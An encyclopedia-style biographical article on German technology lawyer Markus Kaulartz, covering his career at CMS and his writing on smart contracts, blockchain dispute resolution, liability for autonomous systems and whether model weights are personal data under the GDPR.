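# Markus Kaulartz, German technology lawyer at CMS Hasche Sigle

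## Education, career and practice at CMS

Markus Kaulartz is a German technology lawyer and a partner in the Munich office of CMS Hasche Sigle, the German member of the international law firm group CMS. He was a software engineer before he was admitted to practise as a lawyer (Rechtsanwalt) in Germany. He focuses on artificial intelligence, crypto-assets and software contracts. He has co-edited several legal handbooks (Rechtshandbücher), German reference works for practising lawyers in which many authors each explain one area of law. The first, on smart contracts, came out in 2019, and the next, on AI, in 2020.

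Much of the AI work concerns two EU laws. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs the processing of personal data, meaning information relating to an identified or identifiable living person. The AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, sets duties, graded by risk, for those who provide or use AI systems. Morgenthaler (2025) writes in *Pflichten für KI-Modelle* that the GDPR protects the rights of the people the data is about, while the AI Act is product regulation. The AI Act came into force in August 2024 and applies in stages, according to a paper from the German parliament. The EU amended it in July 2026 to make it simpler to apply (EU, 2026).

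A lawyer needs to know how an AI system works to apply either law to it. If a hospital group trains a model on patient records, whether the finished model still contains personal data depends on what training does to the records and whether anyone can extract them. Those technical questions come before the legal one. CMS advertises this kind of knowledge in its profile *Dr. Markus Kaulartz*, saying that clients turn to him when a legal question needs real technical insight. At least one client agrees, calling him "a lawyer and computer scientist" with a hands-on mentality in a comment collected by the directory Legal 500. "Computer scientist" may be generous, since CMS lists no computer science degree for him, only the words "software engineer" with no employer or dates.

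### Training and career

Kaulartz studied law in Bayreuth and Munich and took an additional qualification in economics. German law graduates spend about two years as legal trainees in courts, public authorities and law firms, and must pass a second state examination to qualify for admission. He spent parts of his traineeship at the German embassy in Malawi and at the German University of Administrative Sciences in Speyer. He then completed a doctorate in IT law. According to CMS, he joined the firm in 2014 and became a partner in 2022. He was counsel, a rank just below partner, from 2019, according to an older copy of his biography on a website for executive courses, Coursalytics' *Markus Kaulartz*.

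Kaulartz published his doctoral thesis as a book, *Cloud Computing und Vertragsrecht* (2015). The Japanese union catalogue CiNii lists it as a 2015 thesis of the Ludwig-Maximilians-Universität in Munich, so he was already at CMS when it appeared. According to its subtitle, the book is a legal study with particular attention to "PaaS clouds". In a common division of the cloud business, described by Reintzsch (2013), infrastructure as a service (IaaS) gives the customer computing power and storage, platform as a service (PaaS) provides a platform, for instance one for developing software, and software as a service (SaaS) provides the finished program.

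### The contract problem behind the thesis

The German Civil Code has specific rules for a number of contract types, but not for cloud contracts. Someone therefore has to decide which existing type fits, and the choice has financial consequences. A working group of the German states' justice ministries examined the possible types in a long report (Justiz NRW, 2017).

If the contract is a lease, the provider must keep the service usable for the whole term. When the service fails, the customer owes only a reduced fee and may be able to claim damages or terminate the contract. Under a service contract (Dienstvertrag), the provider must make an effort but does not have to achieve a particular result, while a contract for work (Werkvertrag) requires a defined result.

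The leading case is the Federal Court of Justice's judgment of 15 November 2006. A provider had installed accounting and stock-management software on a central server and let a customer use it over the internet. The price also covered maintenance, updates, up to 500 megabytes of data per user, daily backups and a telephone hotline. The court applied lease law to the use of the software and the storage space. It treated the agreement as a composite contract, so the hotline and other extras could fall under the rules for service contracts or contracts for work.

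Critics reasonably objected that a lease under the Civil Code must be of a physical thing, and a cloud customer never receives one. Drawing on its earlier cases, the court compared software to a book. People buy a book for its contents, but it is still a physical thing, and software is likewise always stored on a physical medium. A lease also requires only that the customer can use the thing, even without possessing it. By 2017, Justiz NRW reports, most legal writers had come to accept lease law for cloud services, though a few still favored service or work contracts.

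The majority view seems right, mainly because hardly any business pays a monthly fee for accounting software in return for just the provider's best efforts. But lease law is hard on providers, because section 536a of the Civil Code makes a lessor liable, even without fault, for defects that existed when the parties signed, which typically includes software errors. Lease law also leads to arguments about downtime, so contracts often fix an availability rate. A rate of 95 per cent, the example in the report, allows 36 hours of outage in a 30-day month.

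The working group classed IaaS and SaaS as leases in principle. It classed a further model, in which the provider runs a whole process such as sending out newsletters, as a contract for work. PaaS did not get its own heading, although it is arguably the most awkward model because the customer builds its own program on someone else's platform. If that program stops working after an update, the fault may lie in the platform or in the customer's code, and lease law in 2017 gave the provider no general right to change the service without the customer's consent. The catalogue entry for the thesis has no abstract, and the title does not show what position Kaulartz took on these questions. The working group does cite his 2016 article with Susanne Horner on liability for autonomous systems.

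### Practice and clients

His practice now extends beyond the subject of his thesis, though it still includes software contracts. CMS lists AI compliance first, which covers preparing companies for the AI Act, assessing whether a system counts as high-risk, and training models in line with data protection law. It then lists AI governance, meaning a company's internal rules for using AI, and the negotiation of AI, SaaS and other technology contracts. The last group includes smart contracts, compliance with MiCAR (the EU's regulation on markets in crypto-assets) and "physical AI". CMS's *Robotics & Physical AI* defines physical AI as systems that combine machine intelligence with sensors and act on their physical surroundings, from factory automation to care technology.

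Like other law firms, CMS seldom publishes which lawyer did what work for which client. The publicly named clients are credited to the team as a whole. Legal 500 lists seven for the AI practice, four of them by name only: the consultancy Accenture, the testing company DEKRA, the financial publisher Börsenmedien and the medical technology maker GETEMED.

For the other three clients, Noxtua, neoshare and the Deutsches Forschungszentrum für Recht und Informatik (a research centre for law and computer science), the directory also describes the team's work. The team advised the research centre on legal questions about AI. For neoshare, it drafted user agreements for the company's platform and advised on AI development projects. For Noxtua, with which CMS launched a legal AI product, it handled data protection, copyright, licensing and contract law for a joint AI model. Because Noxtua is a business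 partner as well as a client, it is weaker evidence of outside demand than the other six. Chambers, the other large English-language directory, names only the research centre.

The CMS website also lists two acquisitions from 2026 under Kaulartz's name. The firm announced in June that it had advised Edenred on buying the Solutions business unit of The Mobility House, and in October that it had advised Everfield on taking over selly, a Berlin software provider. His role in either deal is not clear from the headlines, but the deals fit the remark in Chambers that he has particular expertise in transactions involving AI and that his clients often come from finance, healthcare and insurance.

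Sources differ on Kaulartz's title. His CMS profile lists him as head of the CMS AI International Focus Group and a member of the CMS AI Board. The page for the firm's start-up programme, which gives him as the main contact in Munich, lists him as co-head of the international AI group and of both the international and German crypto groups. Chambers also uses "co-head". The profile may be more recent, since it includes news from October 2026.

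CMS says that Kaulartz co-edits a leading journal on IT law but does not name it. He has published in several journals that fit this description, among them *Computer und Recht* and *Recht Digital*, but that does not establish that he edits any of them.

### Directory rankings

Legal 500 lists Kaulartz as one of six "leading partners" for artificial intelligence in Germany. The others work at Ashurst, Bird & Bird, Hogan Lovells, Osborne Clarke and Eversheds Sutherland. The directory gives this label only to partners who lead on major deals and have the endorsement of peers and clients. It also names him as joint head of the CMS AI team with Markus Häuser, a specialist in data protection and IT law. Although the chapter covers AI, it describes Kaulartz as a specialist in cryptocurrency and future technologies.

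Chambers gives him a "Spotlight" listing for AI in Germany, whereas it sorts most lawyers in older fields into numbered bands. He has held the listing for one year and is the only CMS lawyer in that category.

Both directories start from submissions in which firms describe their own best work and name clients for researchers to contact. Firms don't put forward dissatisfied clients, which limits the weight of both the warm comments (one client told Legal 500 that Kaulartz is "pretty much the best lawyer I know") and the lukewarm ones ("a reliable lawyer for us", in Chambers). The listings are fair evidence that he has a reputation in a small market, but poor evidence of how he compares with the other five.

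Kaulartz's reputation in AI is recent and followed an earlier one in other areas of technology law. CMS lists twelve awards for him from 2017 to 2025, none of them expressly for AI. The earliest is a mention as "blockchain expert" in the trade magazine *JUVE Rechtsmarkt*. Later ones include recommendations for financial technology and blockchain, recommendations for IT law and data protection, and first place in a legal technology category in 2024.

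### Lectures and memberships

The same shift is visible in his lectures. CMS lists 69 from June 2014 to July 2024, which are grouped by title below.

| Year | Talks | Blockchain and crypto | AI | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2015 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 2016 | 6 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| 2017 | 15 | 14 | 0 | 1 |
| 2018 | 15 | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| 2019 | 16 | 12 | 4 | 0 |
| 2020–2022 | none listed | | | |
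| 2023 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 2024 (to July) | 9 | 0 | 8 | 1 |

Of Kaulartz's 52 talks from 2016 to 2019, 45 were about blockchains or smart contracts. A blockchain is a shared record of transactions, kept on many computers, that is hard to alter afterwards. A smart contract is a program, usually on a blockchain, that automatically carries out agreed steps when set conditions are met. Ten of the 45 talks concerned tokens, the digital units that companies were then selling to raise money, and six concerned arbitration or other ways of settling disputes over smart contracts. His audiences included Ethereum enthusiasts in Stuttgart, energy traders in Essen and the Bavarian justice ministry.

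Kaulartz was already speaking about AI before 2024. Three of his four AI talks in 2019 dealt with machine learning and personal data, and two of those covered federated learning, a method of training one model on data that stays with its various holders. The fourth was about liability for chatbots. Two of his talks in 2015, before his blockchain years, were about liability in automated industry.

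The later rows of the table may be incomplete. The CMS list shows no talks between a Prague lecture in December 2019 and October 2023, and the copy of his biography on Coursalytics ends with the same lecture. Most likely, someone stopped updating the list and later resumed for a while, so the gaps from 2020 to 2022 and since July 2024 are not evidence that he gave no talks. All three talks listed for 2023 took place in October, and all nine for 2024 took place between early May and early July, just as the EU was completing the AI Act. Three of those nine have the Act in their titles.

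Kaulartz lectured on data protection at the Ludwig-Maximilians-Universität in 2016, and on blockchain law at the University of Freiburg and the Technical University of Munich in 2019. The last lecture listed was on law and computer science in practice, at Erlangen on 10 July 2024.

According to CMS, Kaulartz co-founded the Blockchain Arbitration Forum, which he chairs, and the European Blockchain Association. He also belongs to the German blockchain association and the blockchain group at Bitkom, the German digital industry association. In AI, he is a member of the German AI association (KI-Bundesverband), the AI committee of the International Technology Law Association and Bitkom's AI working group. He is also a member of the German Association of Law and Informatics.

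Any role for Kaulartz at the Robotics & AI Law Society (RAILS), a German society founded in 2017, is unverified. His profile lists none, and neither he nor CMS is among the founders, trustees and advisory board members named on the RAILS website.

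## Smart contracts and blockchain law

CMS lists 14 publications by Kaulartz from 2016 to 2018 on blockchains, tokens and smart contracts, and omits at least one more. Much of this work concerns the problem that a program can move money before anyone has checked who is entitled to it.

### How a blockchain and a smart contract work

A blockchain is a shared record that groups transactions into blocks, each containing a digital fingerprint of the previous one. In *Von der Blockchain zum Smart Contract*, an article for the Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung, Kaulartz (2016) wrote that this makes manipulation practically impossible. Altering an old entry would change its block's fingerprint, which would then no longer match the copy in the next block.

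Some blockchains, such as Ethereum, can also run programs. Many computers execute the same code, so no single party can stop it unless the programmer built in a way to do so, as Michèle Finck explains in the conference volume *Smart Contracts* (Fries and Paal 2019).

In a hypothetical example, a passenger pays 10 euros for insurance that pays a fixed 200 euros if a flight arrives more than two hours late. The insurer puts the 200 euros into a smart contract. After the flight, the program receives the landing time from an outside data source, called an oracle. If the delay exceeds two hours, the program sends the money to the passenger, who doesn't need to file a claim or wait for an employee to approve one. Otherwise, it returns the money to the insurer.

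In *Handbuch Blockchain und Smart Contracts*, Hanzl discusses FIZZY, a real product of this kind for flight delays. Insurers were already testing smart contracts for natural-disaster bonds in 2016, according to *Rechtliche Hürden für "Smart Contracts"*, an article Kaulartz wrote that December for the banking magazine *bank und markt* with Jörn Heckmann, then a lawyer at CMS in Hamburg. In 2017 Kaulartz and Frank Püttgen published *Versicherung 4.0*, an article on blockchains and smart contracts in insurance.

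Kaulartz and Heckmann thought the oracle was the obvious place to attack a smart contract from outside, since a hacker could use it to send many programs the same false report that an order had shipped. In the flight example, a false landing time would be enough to trigger a payment. The blockchain protects the record of the payment but does not verify the landing time.

Programmers and lawyers also mean different things by "smart contract". Most programmers use the term for any program that runs on a blockchain, whether or not it has legal significance. In their earlier article *Smart Contracts*, published in the journal Computer und Recht, Kaulartz and Heckmann (2016) proposed defining a smart contract as software that controls, monitors or documents legally relevant acts depending on events that a computer can verify. Such software may also help to conclude contracts, and it does not have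 to run on a blockchain. Finck notes that under such a broad definition, even a standing order at a bank can count as a smart contract.

The broad definition fits the flight insurance, which the insurer could run just as well on its own server. But on a blockchain, the insurer can no longer step in when something goes wrong.

### Whether code can be the contract

In March 2016 Kaulartz wrote in a newspaper that the content of a smart contract comes from its program code, not from a written document. He wrote that the code controls the contract entirely and that even a court has no technical means of intervening. He added that the code must not conflict with the law, but left open whether and how individual statutes would have to be written into the program. Later that year he published "Smart Contracts: Quellcode als Vertragstext" (source code as contract text) in the computer magazine c't.

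By December his emphasis had changed. In their article, he and Heckmann called the slogan "code is law" an error and described smart contracts as a way of automating an exchange, not as contracts in the legal sense. They argued that this was because parts of German law are mandatory and apply whether an agreement is written in code or on paper, and because under the Civil Code a contract's content depends on what the parties intended, which a judge works out from the circumstances as well as the wording.

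The December article traces the slogan "code is law" to the American lawyer Lawrence Lessig, who supposedly presented this vision in a 1999 book. Kaulartz is more careful in his essay in Fries and Paal, where he points out that Lessig did not mean that code makes laws and contracts obsolete. Thomas Riehm explains in the same volume that Lessig was describing the practical effect of code, not its legal force.

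None of this rules out a contract in code. Kaulartz argues in the essay that parties who negotiate individually may choose any language, including Solidity, a programming language for Ethereum. Only their intention matters, not the form in which they express it.

The flight insurance is a harder case because the insurer writes one program for thousands of customers. German law treats such pre-written terms as standard terms, and section 305 of the Civil Code requires that the customer have a reasonable chance to learn their contents. Kaulartz cites Martin Fries for the view that code does not meet this requirement. Kaulartz also considers the possibility that section 305 does not apply, in which case the only question is whether a reasonable recipient would understand the code as a declaration of intent. He thinks the recipient typically would not, so on either view the code alone would not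 bind the passenger.

Riehm agrees, citing an earlier article by Kaulartz, that code can serve as a contract language, but he limits this to cases where both parties understand it. In his view, a business cannot impose code on consumers and must conclude a separate contract in the customer's language, which the program then carries out. For the opposite view, that parties cannot contract in code at all, Riehm cites a 2016 note by Alexander Djazayeri.

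The dispute therefore matters less than it first appears. Its resolution could decide a case between two software companies that exchange only code. But when a passenger buys insurance on a website, the plain-language policy is the contract under both Kaulartz's and Riehm's accounts.

### When code and agreement differ

Suppose the policy promises payment for a late arrival, but the programmer used the departure time by mistake. A plane leaves two and a half hours late, makes up 40 minutes in the air and lands an hour and 50 minutes late. The program pays 200 euros that the insurer does not owe. Another plane leaves slightly less than two hours late and loses time on the way, and the passenger gets nothing despite being entitled to the money.

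Kaulartz and Heckmann argue that the parties' shared intention prevails over faulty code. Their main example is The DAO, an investment fund that ran as a smart contract and let its investors vote on how to use the money. Investors could leave by moving their capital into a kind of subsidiary. In 2016 an unknown person triggered this exit function repeatedly and transferred about 40 to 60 million dollars, much of it other people's money. If code were law, the transfer would have been legal, a result they considered intolerable.

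The founders asked the community to vote on reprogramming the platform to undo the transfer, and a large majority agreed. One co-founder remarked that they had just found their supreme court. Kaulartz and Heckmann accepted that the outcome might sound fair, but objected that it had no legitimacy under the rule of law, and agreed with critics who said it undermined trust in smart contracts generally. They seem right, since a majority that can reverse a theft can also reverse a payment it merely dislikes. An insured passenger also has no reason to expect thousands of strangers to vote on a dispute over 200 euros.

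Programming mistakes are only one source of conflict. Riehm adds that a clause may be void under consumer law, or a party may rescind the contract because of a mistake or deception. In such cases the program still carries out what its developers, when writing it, believed the parties owed each other.

He also points out that smart contracts change who has to sue. Normally a creditor must go to court and prove the claim to get money. Once a smart contract has taken the money, the debtor must sue to get it back. In the flight example this change favors the passenger, which is perhaps why smart contracts look so harmless in insurance. Riehm's own examples are more troubling: a lock that shuts out a tenant in arrears, a device that cuts off the gas in winter and a car that refuses to start after missed loan payments.

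Kaulartz and Heckmann explained the original idea of smart contracts with the example of a car whose on-board computer blocks the ignition when a lease payment is missing. They did not discuss the law on possession. As Riehm explains, German law in principle forbids creditors to interfere with things in someone else's possession without an enforceable court order or similar title, even if the debt is real. Smart contracts that control physical objects therefore face a legal limit that does not apply to those holding only digital money.

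### Reversing a payment and deciding disputes

Blockchain transactions cannot be undone, so the insurer in the departure-time case needs a second payment in the opposite direction. Kaulartz noted in his essay that the injured party then has to leave the automated system, demand the money back and bear the full risk of not getting it. But he rejected code that lets one party halt the program at will, since this would remove the advantages of using a smart contract. He also saw no practical way for a state court to influence a running program, although he mentioned a possible technical interface for courts.

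His solution is arbitration, in which the parties give a private tribunal the power to make a binding decision. He and Heckmann had already suggested that programmers build in access for a neutral third party. Kaulartz developed the idea in a 2017 conference paper, "Smart Dispute Resolution", and set it out again in the 2019 essay. The proposal has a legal part and a technical part.

The legal part is an arbitration agreement. Kaulartz thinks it could in principle take the form of code, but he recommends writing it in ordinary sentences as comments in the program, which the computer skips. This works between businesses, but the Code of Civil Procedure requires a separate written agreement with consumers, and a smart contract does not meet that requirement. The defect disappears if the consumer takes part in the proceedings on the merits. Kaulartz therefore wants arbitration to be quick and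 cheap enough that consumers choose it. He cites PayPal's buyer protection as a model of convenience, though it is not formal arbitration and does not stop users from going to court.

The technical part is a standard library, a ready-made set of functions that programmers can add to their smart contracts. It would work as follows:

1. The program makes the payment but blocks the recipient from using it until a set period has passed.
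2. If either party calls the tribunal within that period, the block stays in place until the case ends.
3. The program sends the tribunal the parties' blockchain addresses, the state of the transaction and the data from any oracles.
4. The tribunal hears the parties, by video if necessary, and signs its decision with a cryptographic key that the program recognizes.
5. The program releases the money according to the decision.

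The winner does not have to enforce anything, because the program already controls the money. Kaulartz acknowledges that this does not work when the claim exceeds the amount in the smart contract, as many claims for damages do. It would not help a passenger who missed a wedding because of the delay.

A greater weakness is that the library brings back some of what he wanted to avoid. Either party can freeze the payment just by starting a case, although neither can stop the program. An insurer with many small claims could do this routinely, unless the arbitration rules made it expensive. Even honest passengers would have to wait for the period to expire before spending their 200 euros, so the product would lose its main attraction, immediate payment.

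Cost is the other obstacle, since one human arbitrator may charge more than the sum in dispute. Kaulartz therefore asks whether software could decide cases. He takes it as agreed that arbitrators may use software as an aid if they make the final decision themselves, but suggests that the parties might also appoint the software itself as arbitrator. It could handle cases that match one already decided, such as his example of a flight delay. If it could not interpret a party's argument, a human could take over.

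According to the legal commentary he cites, an arbitrator must be a natural person with full legal capacity. Kaulartz replies that these requirements served other purposes, such as excluding companies and public authorities, and do not settle whether software can be an arbitrator. His reading of the rules' purpose is fair, but software still meets neither requirement, so a losing party would have an obvious ground for challenging the decision. The idea was part of his public case for smart contract arbitration. *Smart Contract Dispute Resolution* (Kaulartz and Kreis, 2018), a slide presentation, has a separate part on automated dispute resolution.

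### The handbook of 2019

Kaulartz and Tom Braegelmann brought these questions together in the *Rechtshandbuch Smart Contracts*, which C.H. Beck published in 2019. The bookseller Schweitzer describes it as the first legal handbook on the subject in the German-speaking countries.

The book has 19 chapters on about 260 pages. After an introduction, six chapters cover technology and practice, including the complete code of a simple token and a smart contract for settling foreign-exchange trades. The remaining twelve cover legal topics, including contract formation, standard terms, faulty code, consumer protection, choice of law, intellectual property, data protection and insolvency. The chapter on faulty code examines The DAO at length, then discusses preventive measures such as testing, audits and emergency stops.

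Kaulartz and Braegelmann wrote the opening chapter, which reviews existing definitions of a smart contract and proposes a new one. Schnell and Schwaab (2021) quoted their definition two years later. Riehm also contributed to the book. The last chapter has the same title as Kaulartz's essay on dispute resolution and covers many of the same topics, including AI-assisted arbitration. It also covers expert determination, in which a third party settles a particular point instead of the whole dispute. That would suit the flight insurance better than arbitration, since the parties will usually disagree only about when the plane landed.

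In 2019, the law professor Kilian introduced the handbook to practitioners in *Digitale Transformation*, a column for the lawyers' magazine Anwaltsblatt. He noted its emphasis on legal questions and its broad concept of smart contracts, but did not judge the book.

### Tokens and later crypto work

"Die Tokenisierung des Rechts", a 2018 article by Kaulartz and Robin Matzke in the Neue Juristische Wochenschrift, discusses tokens, which may represent something else, such as a share in a company or a claim to interest. The German word "Recht" means both "law" and "right", and the main problem in private law concerns the second meaning.

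If an investor sells a token that stands for a claim against a company, the blockchain shows the buyer as the new holder, but this doesn't settle whether the buyer also acquires the claim. A claim ordinarily passes by agreement between the old and the new creditor. With a traditional bearer bond, it can pass with the paper, but a token has no paper. The handbook has a chapter on whether a token can still count as a bearer bond and what the legislature would have to change. In October 2022, Justiz NRW (2022) wrote that courts and legal writers had still not conclusively settled the legal nature of tokens.

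In August 2017, Kaulartz wrote about the regulation of token sales in Germany. Jünemann and Wirtz (2018) explained that tokens resembling shares or bonds could, depending on their design, fall under German securities law or the rules for other capital investments. For crypto-assets outside existing securities law, the EU regulation MiCAR has replaced much of this national law with EU-wide rules. It has applied in full since 30 December 2024 and requires many issuers to publish an information document and service providers to obtain authorization.

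His later publications mostly concern regulation. In 2021 he and Alexander Schmid published an article on non-fungible tokens, which, unlike coins, are unique and not interchangeable. In 2024 he and Benedikt Holl wrote about the regulation of staking services. In staking, owners of certain cryptocurrencies lock up their coins to help confirm transactions and receive a reward, often through a company that handles the technical side. His CMS profile also features the firm's *Expert Guide to Crypto Regulation*, dated 8 September 2026.

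## AI liability, model training and data protection

Unlike a smart contract, which does what its programmer wrote, a machine that learns may do something nobody wrote, which makes it harder to find someone to blame for an injury. Horner and Kaulartz (2016) address this problem in *Haftung 4.0 Verschiebung des Sorgfaltsmaßstabs bei Herstellung und Nutzung autonomer Systeme*, published in the year's first issue of Computer und Recht. The article concerns the standard of care, the level of caution the law demands. Anyone who falls below it and causes harm is negligent.

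### When a robot injures someone

Suppose a factory robot that sorts metal parts adjusts its movements as it learns. Its arm swings wider than ever before and breaks a worker's wrist. Under German law, the injured person bears the loss unless a statute shifts it to someone else. Section 823(1) of the Civil Code shifts it to anyone who intentionally or negligently injures another person's body, health or property unlawfully. The worker must therefore find a person or company that caused the injury and was at fault. She cannot sue the robot because it has no legal personality.

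Negligence means that the defendant could have foreseen and avoided the harm by taking proper care. The test is objective, so a factory owner who knows little about robots must meet the same standard as a competent one. The justice ministries' working group explained these rules in a report on autonomous systems, Justiz NRW (2019), and drew on "Haftung 4.0" several times. The group credits Horner and Kaulartz with the point that the required effort rises with the likelihood of harm and with the expected benefit. One would expect the second factor to be the size of the possible harm. Perhaps the idea is that a business that gains more from a risky machine should spend more on safety.

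Horner and Kaulartz mainly argue that the more independently a system acts, the less reasonable it is to blame the user for the movement that caused an injury, because the user typically could not foresee it and so could not control it. The user still has duties, which Justiz NRW, citing the article, places mainly in choosing the system, putting it into service and monitoring it. A factory using a robot arm, for example, has to check whether the robot suits the job, meets current safety standards, needs a software update or has behaved oddly. If the arm had already swung too wide twice that week and nobody stopped it, the factory was negligent, even if the third swing was unpredictable.

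These duties are of limited help to the injured worker. Statutory accident insurance covers injuries at work, and in return an employee normally cannot sue her employer unless the employer acted intentionally. She would more naturally sue the company that made the robot. The duties matter more to a visitor hit by the same arm. They also matter to the insurer, which can recover its costs from a grossly negligent employer.

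German courts have developed four duties for manufacturers. *Produkt- und Produzentenhaftung bei selbstständig veränderlichen Systemen* (Wendt and Oberländer 2016) applies them to machines that change their own behavior. The design must be safe, each machine must match the design, the instructions must warn users of the dangers, and the manufacturer must keep monitoring the product after selling it. The required level of safety depends on what was technically possible and reasonable at the time of sale. In a 2009 case about airbags, the Federal Court of Justice held that a safer alternative counts only if it was ready for series production. A sensor that stops a robot's arm on contact would count if manufacturers could already build it into robots at a reasonable cost.

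Even if the manufacturer met all four duties, a system may malfunction in a way its developer could not foresee. Wendt and Oberländer argue that the developer is then not at fault, citing another article that Horner and Kaulartz published in 2016 in the technology law journal InTeR. Their example is a system that has developed further in response to unusual behavior by its user. This is less of a problem with cars, because a car's keeper is liable even without fault. Most other machines have no such rule, so the injured person may have to bear the loss.

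This gap is real but probably narrower than it sounds. Anyone who sells a learning robot can predict that it will sometimes move unexpectedly, and can limit its speed and reach or fence it off, even if no engineer could have predicted the exact swing that broke the worker's wrist. The size of the gap depends largely on how precisely a court requires the manufacturer to have foreseen the accident. Wendt and Oberländer themselves trace most design defects in such systems to human failings, such as wrong assumptions or incomplete data, and see no relevant legal difference from ordinary products at the design stage.

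Legislators could also close the gap by presuming fault or no longer requiring it. The Civil Code already presumes fault in some cases, for example when an employee injures someone while doing the employer's work. The working group declined to recommend a general presumption for autonomous systems and wanted to look for gaps product by product. That seems sensible, because autonomous products differ as widely as lawn mowers and surgical robots. Grützmacher (2016) discussed the same area of law in *Die deliktische Haftung für autonome Systeme*, published in Computer und Recht nine issues after "Haftung 4.0".

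### From fault to defective products

The worker has a second claim against the manufacturer under the Product Liability Act, which requires her to prove a defect but not fault. The working group, citing the law professor Gerhard Wagner, warns against overestimating the practical difference between the two claims. In fault-based claims, the Federal Court of Justice has required manufacturers of defective products since 1968 to prove that they were not at fault. Under the Act too, a manufacturer escapes liability if nobody could have discovered the defect when the product came onto the market.

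The new EU Product Liability Directive, adopted in October 2024, changes several of these rules for products that come onto the market after 9 December 2026:

- Software is expressly a product, including AI systems, whether or not it comes inside a machine. Free open-source software supplied outside a business is exempt.
- A court assessing a defect must consider the product's ability to go on learning after the sale.
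- A manufacturer that still controls the software through updates can be liable for defects that arise later, including those caused by a missing safety update.
- A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume a defect or its causal role once the claimant has shown that it is likely.

The worker would benefit most from the last change, because she has no access to the robot's software or records. The defense for undiscoverable defects remains available, although member states may restrict it. A manufacturer could still use it, but would have to prove that no one could have discovered the flaw that caused the robot's swing at any time while the manufacturer controlled the software.

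The directive does not cover users who merely operate a product. The European Commission proposed separate rules to make fault-based claims over AI easier, but withdrew them in 2025. The factory's liability to a visitor therefore still depends on section 823 and on the duties of selection and monitoring that Horner and Kaulartz discussed in 2016.

### The AI handbook of 2020

Four years after "Haftung 4.0", Kaulartz and Tom Braegelmann followed their smart contract handbook with one on AI, *Rechtshandbuch Artificial Intelligence und Machine Learning* (2020). It lists 48 contributors, most of them practising lawyers, including Kaulartz and four others from CMS. The computer scientists include Oliver Stiemerling, a court-certified expert who wrote the chapter on technical basics. Julia von Buttlar of the financial regulator BaFin wrote about companies' duty of supervision, and Stefan Brink,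 then data protection commissioner of Baden-Württemberg, wrote about the regulators' view of AI with two colleagues.

The book has 15 chapters. It starts with technology and EU policy, then covers liability, contracts, intellectual property and data protection. Shorter chapters cover company, consumer, employment and criminal law, followed by financial supervision, dispute resolution and the use of AI in legal practice. Data protection has eleven contributions, more than any other subject.

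Some contributors continued debates from the smart contract years. Thomas Riehm wrote on whether AI systems can have legal capacity. Falco Kreis, Kaulartz's CMS colleague and co-author on smart contract disputes, divided the use of AI in arbitration and similar procedures into three levels, from simple tasks to full automation. He also examined whether an AI decision can count as an arbitral award, which is the weak point in Kaulartz's idea of using software as an arbitrator.

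Kaulartz and Braegelmann wrote the introduction, which covers definitions of AI, its history and whether AI can apply the law. Michael Lehmann, a Munich professor, wrote the foreword, in which he calls AI ultimately only software improved mainly by big data and insists that humans remain the measure of all things. Kaulartz also wrote two contributions alone. One covers the training of machine-learning models, and without that technical background it is hard to follow the legal question in the other, which is whether a model relates to a person.

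### What training does to a model

A machine-learning model is a program whose behavior depends on numbers, called weights, that are adjusted during training. In five pages, Kaulartz explains eight terms, including feature, label, weight, loss and gradient descent. He uses a hypothetical hospital model with a single weight to show how they fit together.

The model predicts how many days a patient will stay by multiplying the patient's age by the weight. The age is the feature, and the actual length of stay is the label. The weight starts at 0.1. The first patient is 60 years old, so the model predicts 6 days, but she stayed 9. The program squares the error of 3 days to get the loss, which is 9. Gradient descent then moves the weight a small step in the direction that reduces the loss. With a step factor of 0.0001, the calculation is:

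0.1 − 0.0001 × 2 × (6 − 9) × 60 = 0.136

The model would now predict about 8.2 days for her. The second patient is 40 and stayed 4 days, but the model predicts 5.4, so the weight falls to about 0.124. After thousands of patients, the weight settles near a value that fits most of them fairly well. This is supervised learning, because each record contains the right answer. In unsupervised learning, the program looks for patterns without being given the answers.

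### Whether the weights are personal data

The patient records are personal data, and the GDPR applies while the hospital trains the model on them. If the hospital then deletes every record but keeps the model, all that remains of the first two patients' data is the number 0.124. The question is whether that number is still information about them.

That depends on whether the weight relates to a patient whom someone could identify, directly or indirectly, by reasonably likely means. The weight would be lower without the 60-year-old, but that influence is not enough, because nobody can work out from 0.124 alone that she was in the hospital or for how long.

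The answer changes if the hospital trains on her record alone. The weight is still a single number, 0.15, but anyone who knows her age and how the model was trained can multiply the weight by her age and learn that she stayed nine days. Whether weights are personal data therefore depends on the model, its training and what an outsider already knows.

Large language models have billions of weights and can memorize rare passages. In 2021 the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed that they could get an early model, GPT-2, to reproduce hundreds of passages from its training data word for word, including names, telephone numbers and email addresses. Other attacks estimate whether a particular person's data was in the training set. If a model was trained only on data from cancer patients, being in the training set would alone reveal a person's diagnosis.

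If the weights are personal data, the hospital needs a legal basis to keep or sell the model. Patients could ask what information about them it contains and, where the conditions are met, demand its erasure. But the hospital can't delete one patient's contribution to the weight 0.124, because it is mixed with everyone else's. It might have to retrain the model without her record, which is trivial with one weight but can cost millions with billions of them. There are methods for removing the influence of particular data from a model, but it is difficult to prove that they have worked. If the weights are not personal data, these rights apply only to the stored records and to whatever people type into the system or receive from it.

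Kaulartz's 2020 contribution is 15 pages long. According to the outline in Kaulartz and Braegelmann, he first explains when information relates to a person and then applies that test to models, though the headings don't reveal his conclusion. He then considers anonymization, synthetic data (artificial records that imitate real ones) and federated learning as ways to reduce the data protection problem with training data.

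### Federated learning and the legal basis

Federated learning leaves the records with their holders and combines only the results of training. For example, three hospitals might each receive the same starting weight, train the model on their own patient records and send back the new weight. If they return 0.12, 0.13 and 0.14, a central computer averages them to 0.13 and sends that out for the next round. Michael Huth, a professor at Imperial College London, wrote the handbook's technical chapter on the method. He was chief technology officer of XAIN, the Berlin company that later developed Noxtua with CMS.

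Federated learning doesn't guarantee anonymity. If one hospital trains on just the 60-year-old, it sends back 0.136. An observer who knows the starting weight, the step factor and her age can reverse the calculation and get nine days. Larger groups of patients make this harder, and encryption can hide each hospital's contribution from the central computer. But federated learning mainly protects the data during training, so the question about the finished weights remains open.

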